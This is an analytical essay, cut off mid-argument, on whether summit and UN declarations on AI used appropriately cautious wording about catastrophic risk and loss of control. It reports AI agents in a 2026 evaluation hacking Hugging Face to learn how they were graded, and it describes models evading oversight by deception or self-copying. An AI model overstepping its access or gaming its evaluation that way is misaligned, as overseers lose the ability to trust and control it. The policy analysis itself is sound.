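# Was cautious wording about catastrophic risk in intergovernmental AI texts justified?

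## What the texts say about catastrophic risk

Since 2023, governments have issued a series of joint texts on artificial intelligence (AI). Four international summits produced the best-known ones: Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Others came from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, and from the United Nations. The summit texts record what governments were willing to endorse, but they are not treaties and bind nobody.

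Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of societies. In debates on AI, the term mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People might use such a model to make a biological weapon or attack vital computer systems. They might also lose control of an AI system, meaning they could no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. The intergovernmental texts mention these possibilities in guarded terms or leave them out. Defenders of the guarded wording say it suited the uncertain evidence and kept many governments in the discussion. Critics say it left the most advanced AI without international rules and falsely reassured the public that the danger is smaller, or better managed, than the evidence shows.

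The dispute is about hedging, or wording that weakens or blurs a claim about risk. A drafter can hedge by qualifying the claim, attributing it to someone else, burying it in a list or leaving it out. The term is neutral, because a qualifier such as "may" is sometimes accurate.

### Negotiated texts and expert assessments

Two kinds of official document deal with AI risk, and they can describe the same danger quite differently. Governments agree on the wording of a negotiated text, such as a summit declaration or a UN General Assembly resolution. An expert assessment is a report whose wording is decided by the experts who write it. Governments may commission the report, pay for it and choose the panel, but no delegation can delete a sentence from it.

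Governments developed political declarations and scientific reports side by side. Along with its draft declaration for Bletchley, the British government circulated a plan for a panel of academics who would write a yearly "state of the science" report (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, Bloomberg). Each country would nominate its own experts, and the panel would summarise existing research. An interim report of this kind was published in time for the Seoul summit. The UN later divided the work in a similar way. In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 created both a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others talk, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which supplies what the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page calls "evidence-based assessments".

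The Panel's documents and negotiated texts handle uncertainty differently. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a brief on a security breach by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control outright and states that the brief "does not predict severe loss of control". The experts also declined to treat that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. Negotiated texts tend to stop at "may" or "could", so the reader has to guess whether the uncertainty is meant to be reassuring.

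Bletchley offers an unusually clean comparison because the UK, as host, produced both a negotiated declaration and its own chair's statement. In the chair's statement, the UK government wrote that participants had recognised potential harms from misuse and "loss of control" as particularly pressing. The declaration, which every participant had to accept, refers instead to "unintended issues of control". The obvious difference is that the UK could issue its own statement without 28 other signatures.

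### How consensus drafting removes a phrase

Consensus drafting means writing a text so that no participant objects to it. The host circulates a draft. Delegations send it to their ministries and come back with deletions, replacements and additions. The host revises the draft, and the cycle repeats until the objections stop or the summit opens.

There was little time to settle the wording. A draft of the Bletchley text dated 16 October 2023 was in circulation, and officials wanted final wording by 25 October, a week before the meeting. A draft of the Paris text existed by 30 January 2025. The European Union's member states then had to clear it by written procedure, a vote by correspondence. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), the vote opened on 5 February and, after two extensions, closed on the evening of 6 February with every delegation in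 favour. Leaders met on 10 February, so anyone who wanted to change a sentence after the 6th would probably have had to send the text back to the member states over a weekend.

One objection can remove a phrase, while keeping it requires every participant to tolerate it. Suppose each participant independently has a 5% chance of finding a given phrase unacceptable. The phrase then survives with probability 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of participants. That is about 23% for the 29 participants at Bletchley (28 countries and the European Union) and about 1% for the 89 that endorsed the New Delhi text. Real delegations copy allies and trade one phrase for another, so these percentages are not reliable estimates. But a strong phrase becomes less likely to survive as the number of participants grows, even if no government has become more hostile to it.

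This veto has limits. A host can refuse a deletion and let the objector stay away, and the General Assembly can put a resolution to a vote. Both options have drawbacks, though, and these are greatest in a forum whose appeal is that everybody belongs to it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that universal membership gives the Global Dialogue its legitimacy and also makes it hard to get beyond the "lowest common denominator".

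Human rights are also a sensitive subject in these negotiations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared the statements that delegations made at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026. The statements of Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, contained no reference to human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Human rights language has been standard in UN documents for decades. If many countries still leave it out of their statements, a drafter has little reason to expect easy agreement on "loss of control".

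A negotiated text is therefore weak evidence of what any one government believes. If a strong phrase is missing, someone may have removed it or nobody may have proposed it, and the finished text looks the same either way.

### The four summits

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the strongest sentence in the summit series. The fourth paragraph of the UK government's text states without qualification that "particular safety risks arise" at the frontier of AI. It then says that "Substantial risks may arise" from misuse and problems of control, and that "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". It gives as a reason that the models' capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". No other summit text contains the word "catastrophic". The declaration is less definite about the response. Its signatories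 resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", partly through future summits.

The AI Seoul Summit produced two texts on successive days, and the second was much more specific about grave risks. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the first, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which the Australian government has republished together with the second. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and mentioned a "broad range of risks", but named no grave one. The next day, ministers from a larger group wrote of "severe risks" and described two ways they could arise. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might have the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards,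 or copying and adapting itself without permission.

The Seoul ministers did not define "severe", but they promised to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". They aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The word "catastrophic" disappeared between the first summit and the second, but Seoul was not a retreat, because the description of the danger became more exact.

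The final statement of the Paris summit shifted the focus to access to AI, open models, jobs and energy. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the word "risks" occurs once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but wrote only "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" about what those meetings had achieved. The statement doesn't mention thresholds, though the Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals on them ready for Paris.

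The governments in New Delhi organised their declaration around seven "Chakras", or pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency, economic growth and trust. In the text posted by the Indian embassy in Serbia (Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026)), the paragraph on trust is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration.

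One sentence in the 2026 New Delhi text closely resembles one in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of ways to address them, was "especially urgent". The New Delhi signatories noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence refers to "security aspects" instead of "risks", calls understanding them important rather than urgent, and omits the clause about ways to address the problem.

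### The G7, the OECD and the United Nations

The summit drafters kept referring to the other texts. In Seoul the leaders supported the G7's Hiroshima code, whose full title addresses it to "Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems", mainly companies. They also welcomed the updated OECD AI Principles, a general standard for trustworthy AI, and General Assembly resolution 78/265, adopted by consensus in March 2024, which they credited with having "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards". In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, UN members committed to starting the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and the OECD's 2024 report on possible future risks belong with the expert assessments.

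Resolution 78/265 is titled "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development", which reflects how the UN usually approaches catastrophic risk. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" also appears in the Seoul texts and the Paris statement, and the organisers of the Global Dialogue used it as the name of a theme. With this phrase, governments can endorse safety as a quality of good products without specifying what an unsafe product might do. This is diplomatically useful because states can sign a text containing it whether they doubt every catastrophic scenario or fear them all.

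The newest UN text is an 18-page summary of the July 2026 Dialogue, which its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. They drew it up to reflect what the delegations had said. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" they observed. These are that AI holds great promise, provided its opportunities "are weighed against its risks"; that gaps in computing power, skills and infrastructure decide which countries benefit; that human rights, and children in particular, need protection at every stage; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four concerns catastrophic risk or loss of control.

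The topic did come up at the event. The Panel presented its preliminary report there. Days earlier, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had warned that "science currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The organisers also gave safety its own session, and the recording of it, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, runs to almost three hours. Civil society groups wanted the summary to go further and include precautionary red lines, including one against AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

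The four points were meant to record where governments were converging, so they may omit catastrophic risk simply because governments were not converging on it. But the co-chairs had some freedom in what they listed. They included human rights as an area of convergence, although the scholars at EJIL: Talk! read the national statements as evidence of division on that subject.

### Four forms of hedging

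Qualifying verbs are the most visible form of cautious wording. "May" and "could" appear throughout the Bletchley and Seoul texts, often with a second qualifier. The Seoul ministers wrote, for example, that severe risks "could be posed by the potential model or system capability" to evade oversight. One way to test a qualifier is to delete it and see whether the sentence becomes false. The ministers needed "could" to state how much was known. Without it, they would have made the much stronger claim that models already posed severe risks of this kind in May 2024. "Potential" is padding, because the sentence means the same thing without it. The same document's phrase about mitigations states the condition under which a risk would be severe, which an engineer would want to know.

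The texts also qualify their promises. In the Bletchley Declaration, "as appropriate" lets each government decide whether to act at all, but it doesn't soften the description of the danger.

Attribution means assigning a claim to someone else, usually with a phrase like "some experts believe". That phrase does not occur in any of the four summits' texts. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments described frontier risks in their own voice, so critics are wrong to treat these documents as uniformly evasive. Attribution plays a smaller part. The Seoul ministers "note the publication" of the interim scientific report, and diplomats favour "note" because it commits nobody to the contents. UN News also used attribution the day before the Geneva Dialogue opened. The headline, in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), puts "catastrophic harm" in quotation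 marks and attributes it to warnings from unnamed sources.

A reporter ought to put Bengio's name on his sentence about what science cannot guarantee. But attributing a finding becomes a hedge when a government has accepted it and still presents it as the opinion of others.

Listing a grave risk with many other concerns makes it look no more serious than the rest. The participants at Bletchley agreed that a series of ten concerns "needs to be addressed", with safety sixth, between regulation and human oversight. This did little damage because a whole paragraph on frontier risk follows. The Paris statement has no such paragraph. "Safe" is the fifth of seven adjectives describing the AI that the signatories want, and "questions of safety" appears in the same sentence as gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. An umbrella phrase goes further by replacing the list altogether.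 The Seoul leaders' phrase "broad range of risks" covers a biased hiring tool and an engineered pandemic equally well.

An item's position in a list proves little by itself. The civil society request that CADE described puts weapons of mass destruction last of five red lines, after biometric surveillance and social scoring, but the groups making it were clearly not playing down the risk. It matters more whether a text indicates that the items differ in scale.

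Omission is the hardest form of caution to judge because there is no sentence to examine. A topic may be missing because it falls outside the text's scope. The Paris statement carried a note limiting it to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits" (Digital Watch, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). That rule excludes military AI before drafting begins. A topic may also be missing because the host built the summit around other subjects, such as access and growth, or because someone deleted a sentence about it. Telling these explanations apart requires drafts.

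### What the drafts reveal

Journalists saw the Bletchley text while governments were still negotiating it. Milligan and Deutsch quoted passages from the 16 October 2023 draft, which can be compared with the declaration that governments issued about two weeks later.

| Draft, 16 October 2023 | Final text, November 2023 |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
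| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| The most significant risks "arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" misuse or issues of control |
| "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
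| AI "must be designed" to be safe | AI "should be designed" to be safe |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

The drafters kept "catastrophic", the word that made the headlines, and changed "significant" harm to "serious" harm, which is arguably slightly stronger. This counts in their favour. Twenty-nine participants, including China and the United States, accepted "catastrophic" in a text on AI, so consensus drafting does not necessarily remove strong language.

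Most of the edits around that word, though, softened the text. "Dangerous" occurs four times in the passages that Bloomberg quoted but never in the final declaration. "Arise" became "may arise", and "must" became "should". The biggest loss is the clause about AI systems that might seek influence and reduce human control, which was the only quoted passage that would show a lay reader what a control problem looks like. Its replacement refers to alignment with human intent, a technical phrase in which specialists will recognise the same worry but most other people will not.

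Some of the changes are defensible. "Seek" attributes purposes to software, and many researchers in 2023 would have objected to it. The final version also includes a remark, absent from the quoted draft, that frontier capabilities are hard to predict, which adds to the warning. The draft came from a British government that was campaigning for the "catastrophic" label, so it was an opening negotiating position rather than a neutral statement of the evidence. Bloomberg did not report which delegation asked for which change, but it did report that the EU wanted the agreed approach to cover the possibility of losing control of advanced systems, so pressure on this point came from more than one side.

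On 10 February 2026, officials in Brussels sent member states' delegations a draft of the New Delhi declaration (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). Neither the draft nor the version that governments endorsed nine days later contains the word "risk". The paragraph on secure and trusted AI is the same in both, and the visible changes elsewhere are mostly corrections to the English, such as "complimentarily" to "complementarity".

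Nobody softened the safety paragraph in the last nine days, but the cover page already describes the draft as "revised", so an earlier version may have contained more. Either the softening happened before 10 February or no version covered catastrophic risk. The second explanation is plausible, though not proven, because the seven pillars are built on skills, access and growth, which leaves no natural place for the topic.

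Paris looks much the same. Transformer's *Leaked* printed the full draft of 30 January 2025, which matches the final statement almost word for word. The version that went to EU delegations on 7 February came with "a minor update in the title", according to the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Transformer also reported a clue about intent: the head of the summit, Anne Bouverot, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". If the organisers thought that, they had no reason to put the subject in their first draft, and no delegation would have needed to strike it out.

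A common defence of the texts is that many governments cannot agree on strong wording. This fits Bletchley reasonably well, where the host proposed strong language and negotiators trimmed it. So far, there is no sign in the Paris and New Delhi drafts that anyone proposed such language, and if nobody did, a veto cannot explain its absence.

### Four tests of "appropriate"

People who call the wording appropriate, or inappropriate, are often answering different questions. It helps to keep four tests apart.

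Wording was accurate if it matched the evidence available at the time. Governments in November 2023 could rely only on what researchers knew then, so an incident in the summer of 2026 does not show that their wording was inaccurate. This test works well for statements but poorly for omissions. The New Delhi declaration, for example, does not mention catastrophic risk, so the test cannot find it inaccurate on that subject. The UN panel stressed a further difficulty, called the evidence dilemma, in its July 2026 release, Xinhua reported. By the time the evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Accurately saying that a harm "may" occur is therefore compatible with acting now as well as with waiting.

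A text's effect on action is what happened because of its wording. Mild language might have kept governments in the talks long enough to build testing institutes and shared science, but it might also have made it easier for them to do nothing. The Seoul promise on thresholds is a good case to check, since it had a subject and a rough deadline. Showing that the wording caused action or inaction is much harder than showing whether action followed, because governments that want no rules also tend to prefer soft texts.

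The third test is whether a stronger text was obtainable. It is fairer to compare a declaration with what the same participants would have accepted that week than with what an independent scientist would have written. The Bletchley Declaration gives a rough minimum, since 29 participants accepted it in 2023, but it does not show what 60 or 89 would have accepted later, under different governments. Where a host never sought stronger wording, nobody knows whether participants would have accepted it.

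A text can mislead members of the public who did not attend the talks, even if every sentence in it is true. An official who was there knows that "issues of control" covers an AI system evading its operators, but a newspaper reader may think it means a software fault. Governments can therefore fail to be candid even after securing the strongest text available, because they are free to go beyond the agreed words when they speak to their own citizens. The British hosts did so when they wrote "loss of control" in the UK government's own account of the summit.

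## The case for cautious wording

Defenders of cautious wording about catastrophic risk give three reasons. Some say that the evidence is too thin for an official text to assert the danger. Others say that a body representing nearly every state keeps its authority by keeping to what its members agree on. Still others object that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing through discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes and the like.

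The last complaint comes from writers defending a particular summit text. The most careful work on evidence and legitimacy, however, was about whether forecasts should guide policy and how a UN panel should work. Using that work to defend diplomatic wording requires a further inference, which is not always valid.

### Thin evidence

The evidence argument can be put like this:

- Governments should assert in an official text only what they can justify to reasonable people who doubt it.
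- Nobody can yet justify, to that standard, a claim about how likely an AI catastrophe is.
- So governments should not assert in an official text that an AI catastrophe is likely.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no such justification exists. They considered each way a forecaster might persuade a sceptic. They were mainly discussing human extinction, a much higher threshold than mass deaths or societal breakdown.

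One way to estimate a risk is to look at a set of similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

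A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable model, as astronomers do for asteroids. They estimate the frequency of large impacts, which nobody has seen, by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. This works because the system is purely physical. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and political choices, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

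That leaves personal judgement, and in one forecasting tournament the estimates of well-informed participants differed by a factor of 100 or more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a forecaster's track record cannot settle whom to believe. Suppose that forecaster F always reports the true probability of an event, and that G does the same but never goes below 1%. G will overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about 1% of events, and by little on each. If G's floor is ε, the average gap between their scores is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier score. Chance variation in the scores is much larger than this, so showing that F is better would take about 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. With a 1% floor, that is a hundred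 million forecasts and a trillion forecasts, respectively.

The result depends heavily on the lowest probability the forecaster gives. For a forecaster who never went below 10%, the same formula gives about ten thousand forecasts under the logarithmic rule, which a busy forecasting site could collect. But those forecasts would still be about elections and wars, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to AI.

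The other premise, about what governments may assert, is political. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not restrict anyone's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants restrictions, such as a ban on releasing powerful models openly. For the same reason, they examine why forecasters might exaggerate the danger and set aside why forecasters might understate it.

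This is a strong argument against restricting people on the basis of a guess, but a weaker one against a sentence in a declaration. The summit texts are not binding and contain no probabilities. When governments wrote at Bletchley that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", they made a claim about what could happen, which can be defended without a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagreed with a one-sentence warning about extinction that hundreds of prominent people signed in 2023, but they praised its bluntness because it expressed a worry without attaching a number. They also want governments to act, through policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

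*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity, whose effects spread through the economy over decades, and argues that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies. Its definition of speculative risk matters for official wording. A risk is speculative if nobody yet knows whether its true size is zero and further research could settle the question. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the doubt. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk, because no amount of observation now will reveal whether it will happen.

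By this definition, the most speculative danger they discuss is catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against the intentions of its developers and users. They expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with serious ones, so a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would not be given more serious work. They accept that a system might behave well in tests and badly later, and that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on.

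They also expect experts to go on disagreeing, because the two camps start from different worldviews. They therefore advise policymakers to prefer measures that people in both camps can accept. This advice could also apply to wording, since a declaration that treated catastrophe as a leading concern would adopt one camp's outlook. Yet they also make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, through research funding, monitoring and incident reporting. Astronomers dealt with the asteroid YR4 by stating a 2% chance of impact and continuing to measure. Naming a speculative risk helps governments get researchers to investigate it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts AI development, rejects the idea that policymakers can put speculative risks in a separate category and give them lower priority.

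Kapoor and Narayanan returned to precaution in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before harm has appeared, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. They think precaution is sometimes right but needs a stronger justification than other policies. They would rather strengthen defences throughout society, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and grid operators find flaws in their software. They do not discuss declarations, but someone who fears emergency powers has a reason to want calm official language, since a government could cite an alarming text to justify using those powers.

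In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) then revised part of their view in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They concede that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast hacking ability could improve. They maintain that the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. They now call for urgent action on cyberattacks by AI agents, and for defences against other specific risks such as biological ones.

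The most prominent sceptics of extinction forecasts now want governments to act on particular dangers. Their position would favour describing specific dangers in a declaration, as the Seoul ministers did.

Other researchers still see ways to describe the risk. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes but points out that policymakers can ask experts to express their uncertainty in ways other than as a probability. *Dark Speculation* (2025) starts from the deeper difficulty that nobody can list all the events to which frontier AI might lead, so probabilities lose much of their meaning. It proposes constructing catastrophic scenarios systematically and then analysing them. Neither approach would lead a drafter to leave the subject out.

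### Legitimacy and breadth

Many governments may not want a claim in a joint text even if it is well supported. Tony Oweke encountered this problem when he represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he says a scientific body needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility to advise governments. It has political legitimacy when governments find it responsive to their priorities and representative of different national circumstances. It has scientific credibility when its experts use rigorous methods and are free to present evidence "even when it is uncomfortable for governments".

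Governments may ignore a scientific assessment if they have no part in it, but too much interference makes people distrust the science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) manages this tension with elaborate procedures in which governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence. This slows the work. An assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

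Negotiators argued about how much influence governments should have over the UN's AI panel, which has to report every year. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give administrative guidance, and a larger part in nominating experts. Wealthier countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed to protect the panel from large technology companies, although four of its forty experts hold their main posts at such companies. They also confined UN agencies to administrative support, because the agencies were competing for money and mandates. They could not agree on detailed working principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls "a vague resolution out of political expediency", and the panel has had to write its own rules.

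The UN's AI panel is probably the best example of what vague wording can achieve. Governments with incompatible views created it, and its experts could then decide how to work and what form their reports should take. But because the wording was vague, its forty members, most of them unfamiliar with the UN, also had to invent procedures while preparing their first annual report.

Governments also wanted different things from the panel. When the General Assembly appointed its members, the United Kingdom stressed independence, rigour and diverse perspectives, China asked for capacity-building to be a "core issue", and Iran spoke up for developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. At a discussion on AI diplomacy that February, speakers valued the UN as the only forum where every country has an equal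 seat, and said governance must balance opportunity with safety (*Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026)).

In a companion essay, *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (2026), Oweke explains why an equal seat matters so much to many developing countries. They feel that others wrote the rules on international tax and debt, and have found them painful to correct. They want to help write the rules on AI before they come to depend on technology and standards from elsewhere.

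He does not defend soft wording, but his account supplies most of what a defender would need:

- A joint text has authority with nearly all states only if they can recognise their own priorities in it.
- States rank the dangers and benefits of AI differently, and for many of them access and capacity come first.
- A text that put catastrophic risk near the top would look like the agenda of the few countries that build frontier AI or worry most about it.
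- So a body that wants authority everywhere should keep to common ground and leave disputed judgements to others.

The argument is stronger if the text is one step in a longer process. The summaries of the Global Dialogue will feed into consultations among governments, which will in turn feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact that Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. At that review, member states could give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, begin work on a legal instrument or shut down the UN's AI institutions. A diplomat might reasonably accept a bland summary in 2026 to keep doubtful countries involved until the more important decisions at the review.

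But Oweke's reasoning justifies cautious wording much less in an expert assessment than in a negotiated text. United Nations University (2025) argues that scientific bodies keep their credibility when they assess evidence and leave regulation to others. The UN panel has promised to weigh evidence "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism", a standard that Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* quotes and criticises. Under both standards, experts should leave policy choices to governments but should not omit a finding because some governments dislike it. Anyone who excuses a mild declaration because scientists will speak frankly elsewhere should therefore want governments to pass on what the scientists say.

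The need for broad agreement is also a weaker reason for cautious wording outside the UN. A summit's host chooses whom to invite and can accept fewer signatures, whereas the UN's claim to authority depends on including every country.

### Crowding out

Opposition to talk of catastrophe can also come from people who want strong rules on AI. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

- Governments have only so much attention, negotiating time and money to spend on AI.
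- Warnings of a speculative disaster take a larger share of these than they deserve.
- Present harms are real and urgent, and they get less attention as a result.
- So official texts should drop the speculative disaster and deal with present harms.

Two days after the Paris summit ended, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit* (2025), called its statement a "welcome shift" away from the safety rhetoric of earlier summits, which had focused on existential threats. They were glad that it instead addressed sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. They think a policy that puts workers first needs antitrust action, incentives for technology that helps people do their jobs, and strong unions. They also think regulators must stop grouping every issue under safety.

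Supporters of cautious wording also argue, as the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, did in Paris, that calls for regulation in the name of safety often come from large AI companies, which would benefit if costly rules kept out smaller rivals. That is a good reason to check the companies' claims independently, but it does not make the claims false, and it has little bearing on warnings from academics who have nothing to sell.

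Tasioulas and colleagues called the Paris summit a missed opportunity because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a shared approach to regulation. They welcomed its choice of subjects but wanted firmer commitments on them. Their essay therefore gives good support for changing the topic, but little for cautious wording in general.

MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, attacks the safety agenda more directly. He thinks policymakers in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse science-fiction fears but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted "AI safety" as a flexible term that could cover real problems and placate people who feared extinction. In his view the far-fetched scenarios "have always been a distraction", and Paris was a chance to push them aside for good.

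The only risks MacCarthy would drop are loss of control and extinction, though. Those he considers real include unprecedented cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons that non-experts could build with AI's help, disinformation and algorithmic bias. Some of these could cause mass deaths, so they count as catastrophic risks in the usual sense. He also praises the British and American institutes that tested frontier models before release, and he approved when Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute to reflect its work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

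On that basis, he should have approved of the Seoul ministers naming chemical and biological weapons, but not of their naming the evasion of human oversight. He should also have been unhappy with the Paris statement, whose only mention of risks concerns information integrity. It omits loss of control, as he wished, but also omits weapons.

The idea that catastrophe deserves a smaller share of attention needs some ranking of risks, and *AI as Normal Technology* offers one. Narayanan and Kapoor list discrimination, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press among the harms AI could do across whole societies. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these matter far more than the catastrophic scenarios, because they come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests with AI's help. The ranking depends on that condition, so someone who doubts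 that AI will stay under human control has no reason to accept it.

Sinha (2026) repeated the complaint in September, writing in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public debate and policy conversations about AI that month. By his count, this has happened at least once a year since an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in AI development. The triggers this time were the Hugging Face incident and the public resignation of a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These examples show that warnings can dominate a news cycle, but showing that they displace work on present harms would also require evidence of what policymakers stopped doing.

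### Where the arguments pull apart

Suppose researchers found a sound way to measure the danger and put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%. Anyone who had favoured cautious wording because the evidence was thin would then have to oppose it, since a government that left out the finding would be withholding a claim it could justify. The legitimacy argument would still hold as long as enough states preferred to discuss other things.

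The argument that catastrophic risk crowds out other issues can be made with or without claiming that the evidence for it is weak. MacCarthy objects to focusing on certain risks because they are speculative, so good evidence would undo his objection. A defender of cautious wording could instead argue only that summit time is limited. A summit lasts a day or two, and its host might spend that time on labour rights because another forum could deal with catastrophe. That would justify leaving catastrophe out even if the evidence were excellent, provided the other forum existed and addressed it.

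A strict standard of evidence would also affect subjects that critics of safety talk want to keep. The Paris statement, for example, covers the future of work, though nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that economic effects are easier to forecast than extinction, and that less is at stake if the forecast is wrong. That is a reason to hedge less about jobs, but the standard would still apply to claims about them.

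The search for common ground can also have awkward results. Several delegations left human rights out of their statements at the Geneva Dialogue, so a drafter who kept only what every government was eager to say might have to remove human rights, which Tasioulas and colleagues were pleased to find in the Paris text.

Different arguments for caution apply to different edits of the Bletchley draft. Thin evidence justifies changing "arise" to "may arise", but not removing the clause about AI systems that "may seek" influence, because that clause was already qualified and a scientist who disliked "seek" could have replaced the verb. Better arguments for the removal are that some delegation could not accept the original, or that a vivid image would have dominated the headlines.

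The New Delhi declaration is even harder to defend on the grounds that evidence was limited. Limited evidence would have justified a statement that nobody knows how large the danger is, but the declaration doesn't include one. Its defenders therefore have to show either that governments would have rejected such a statement or that it would have taken more attention than it deserved.

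## The case against cautious wording

Critics of the mild texts accept much of what the defenders say about uncertainty but draw the opposite conclusion. They think that if nobody can say how likely an AI catastrophe is, and nobody could undo one, governments should already be acting and warning. They also argue that a danger missing from a joint text gets no institution to deal with it, and that the public takes the omission as good news.

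### Precaution

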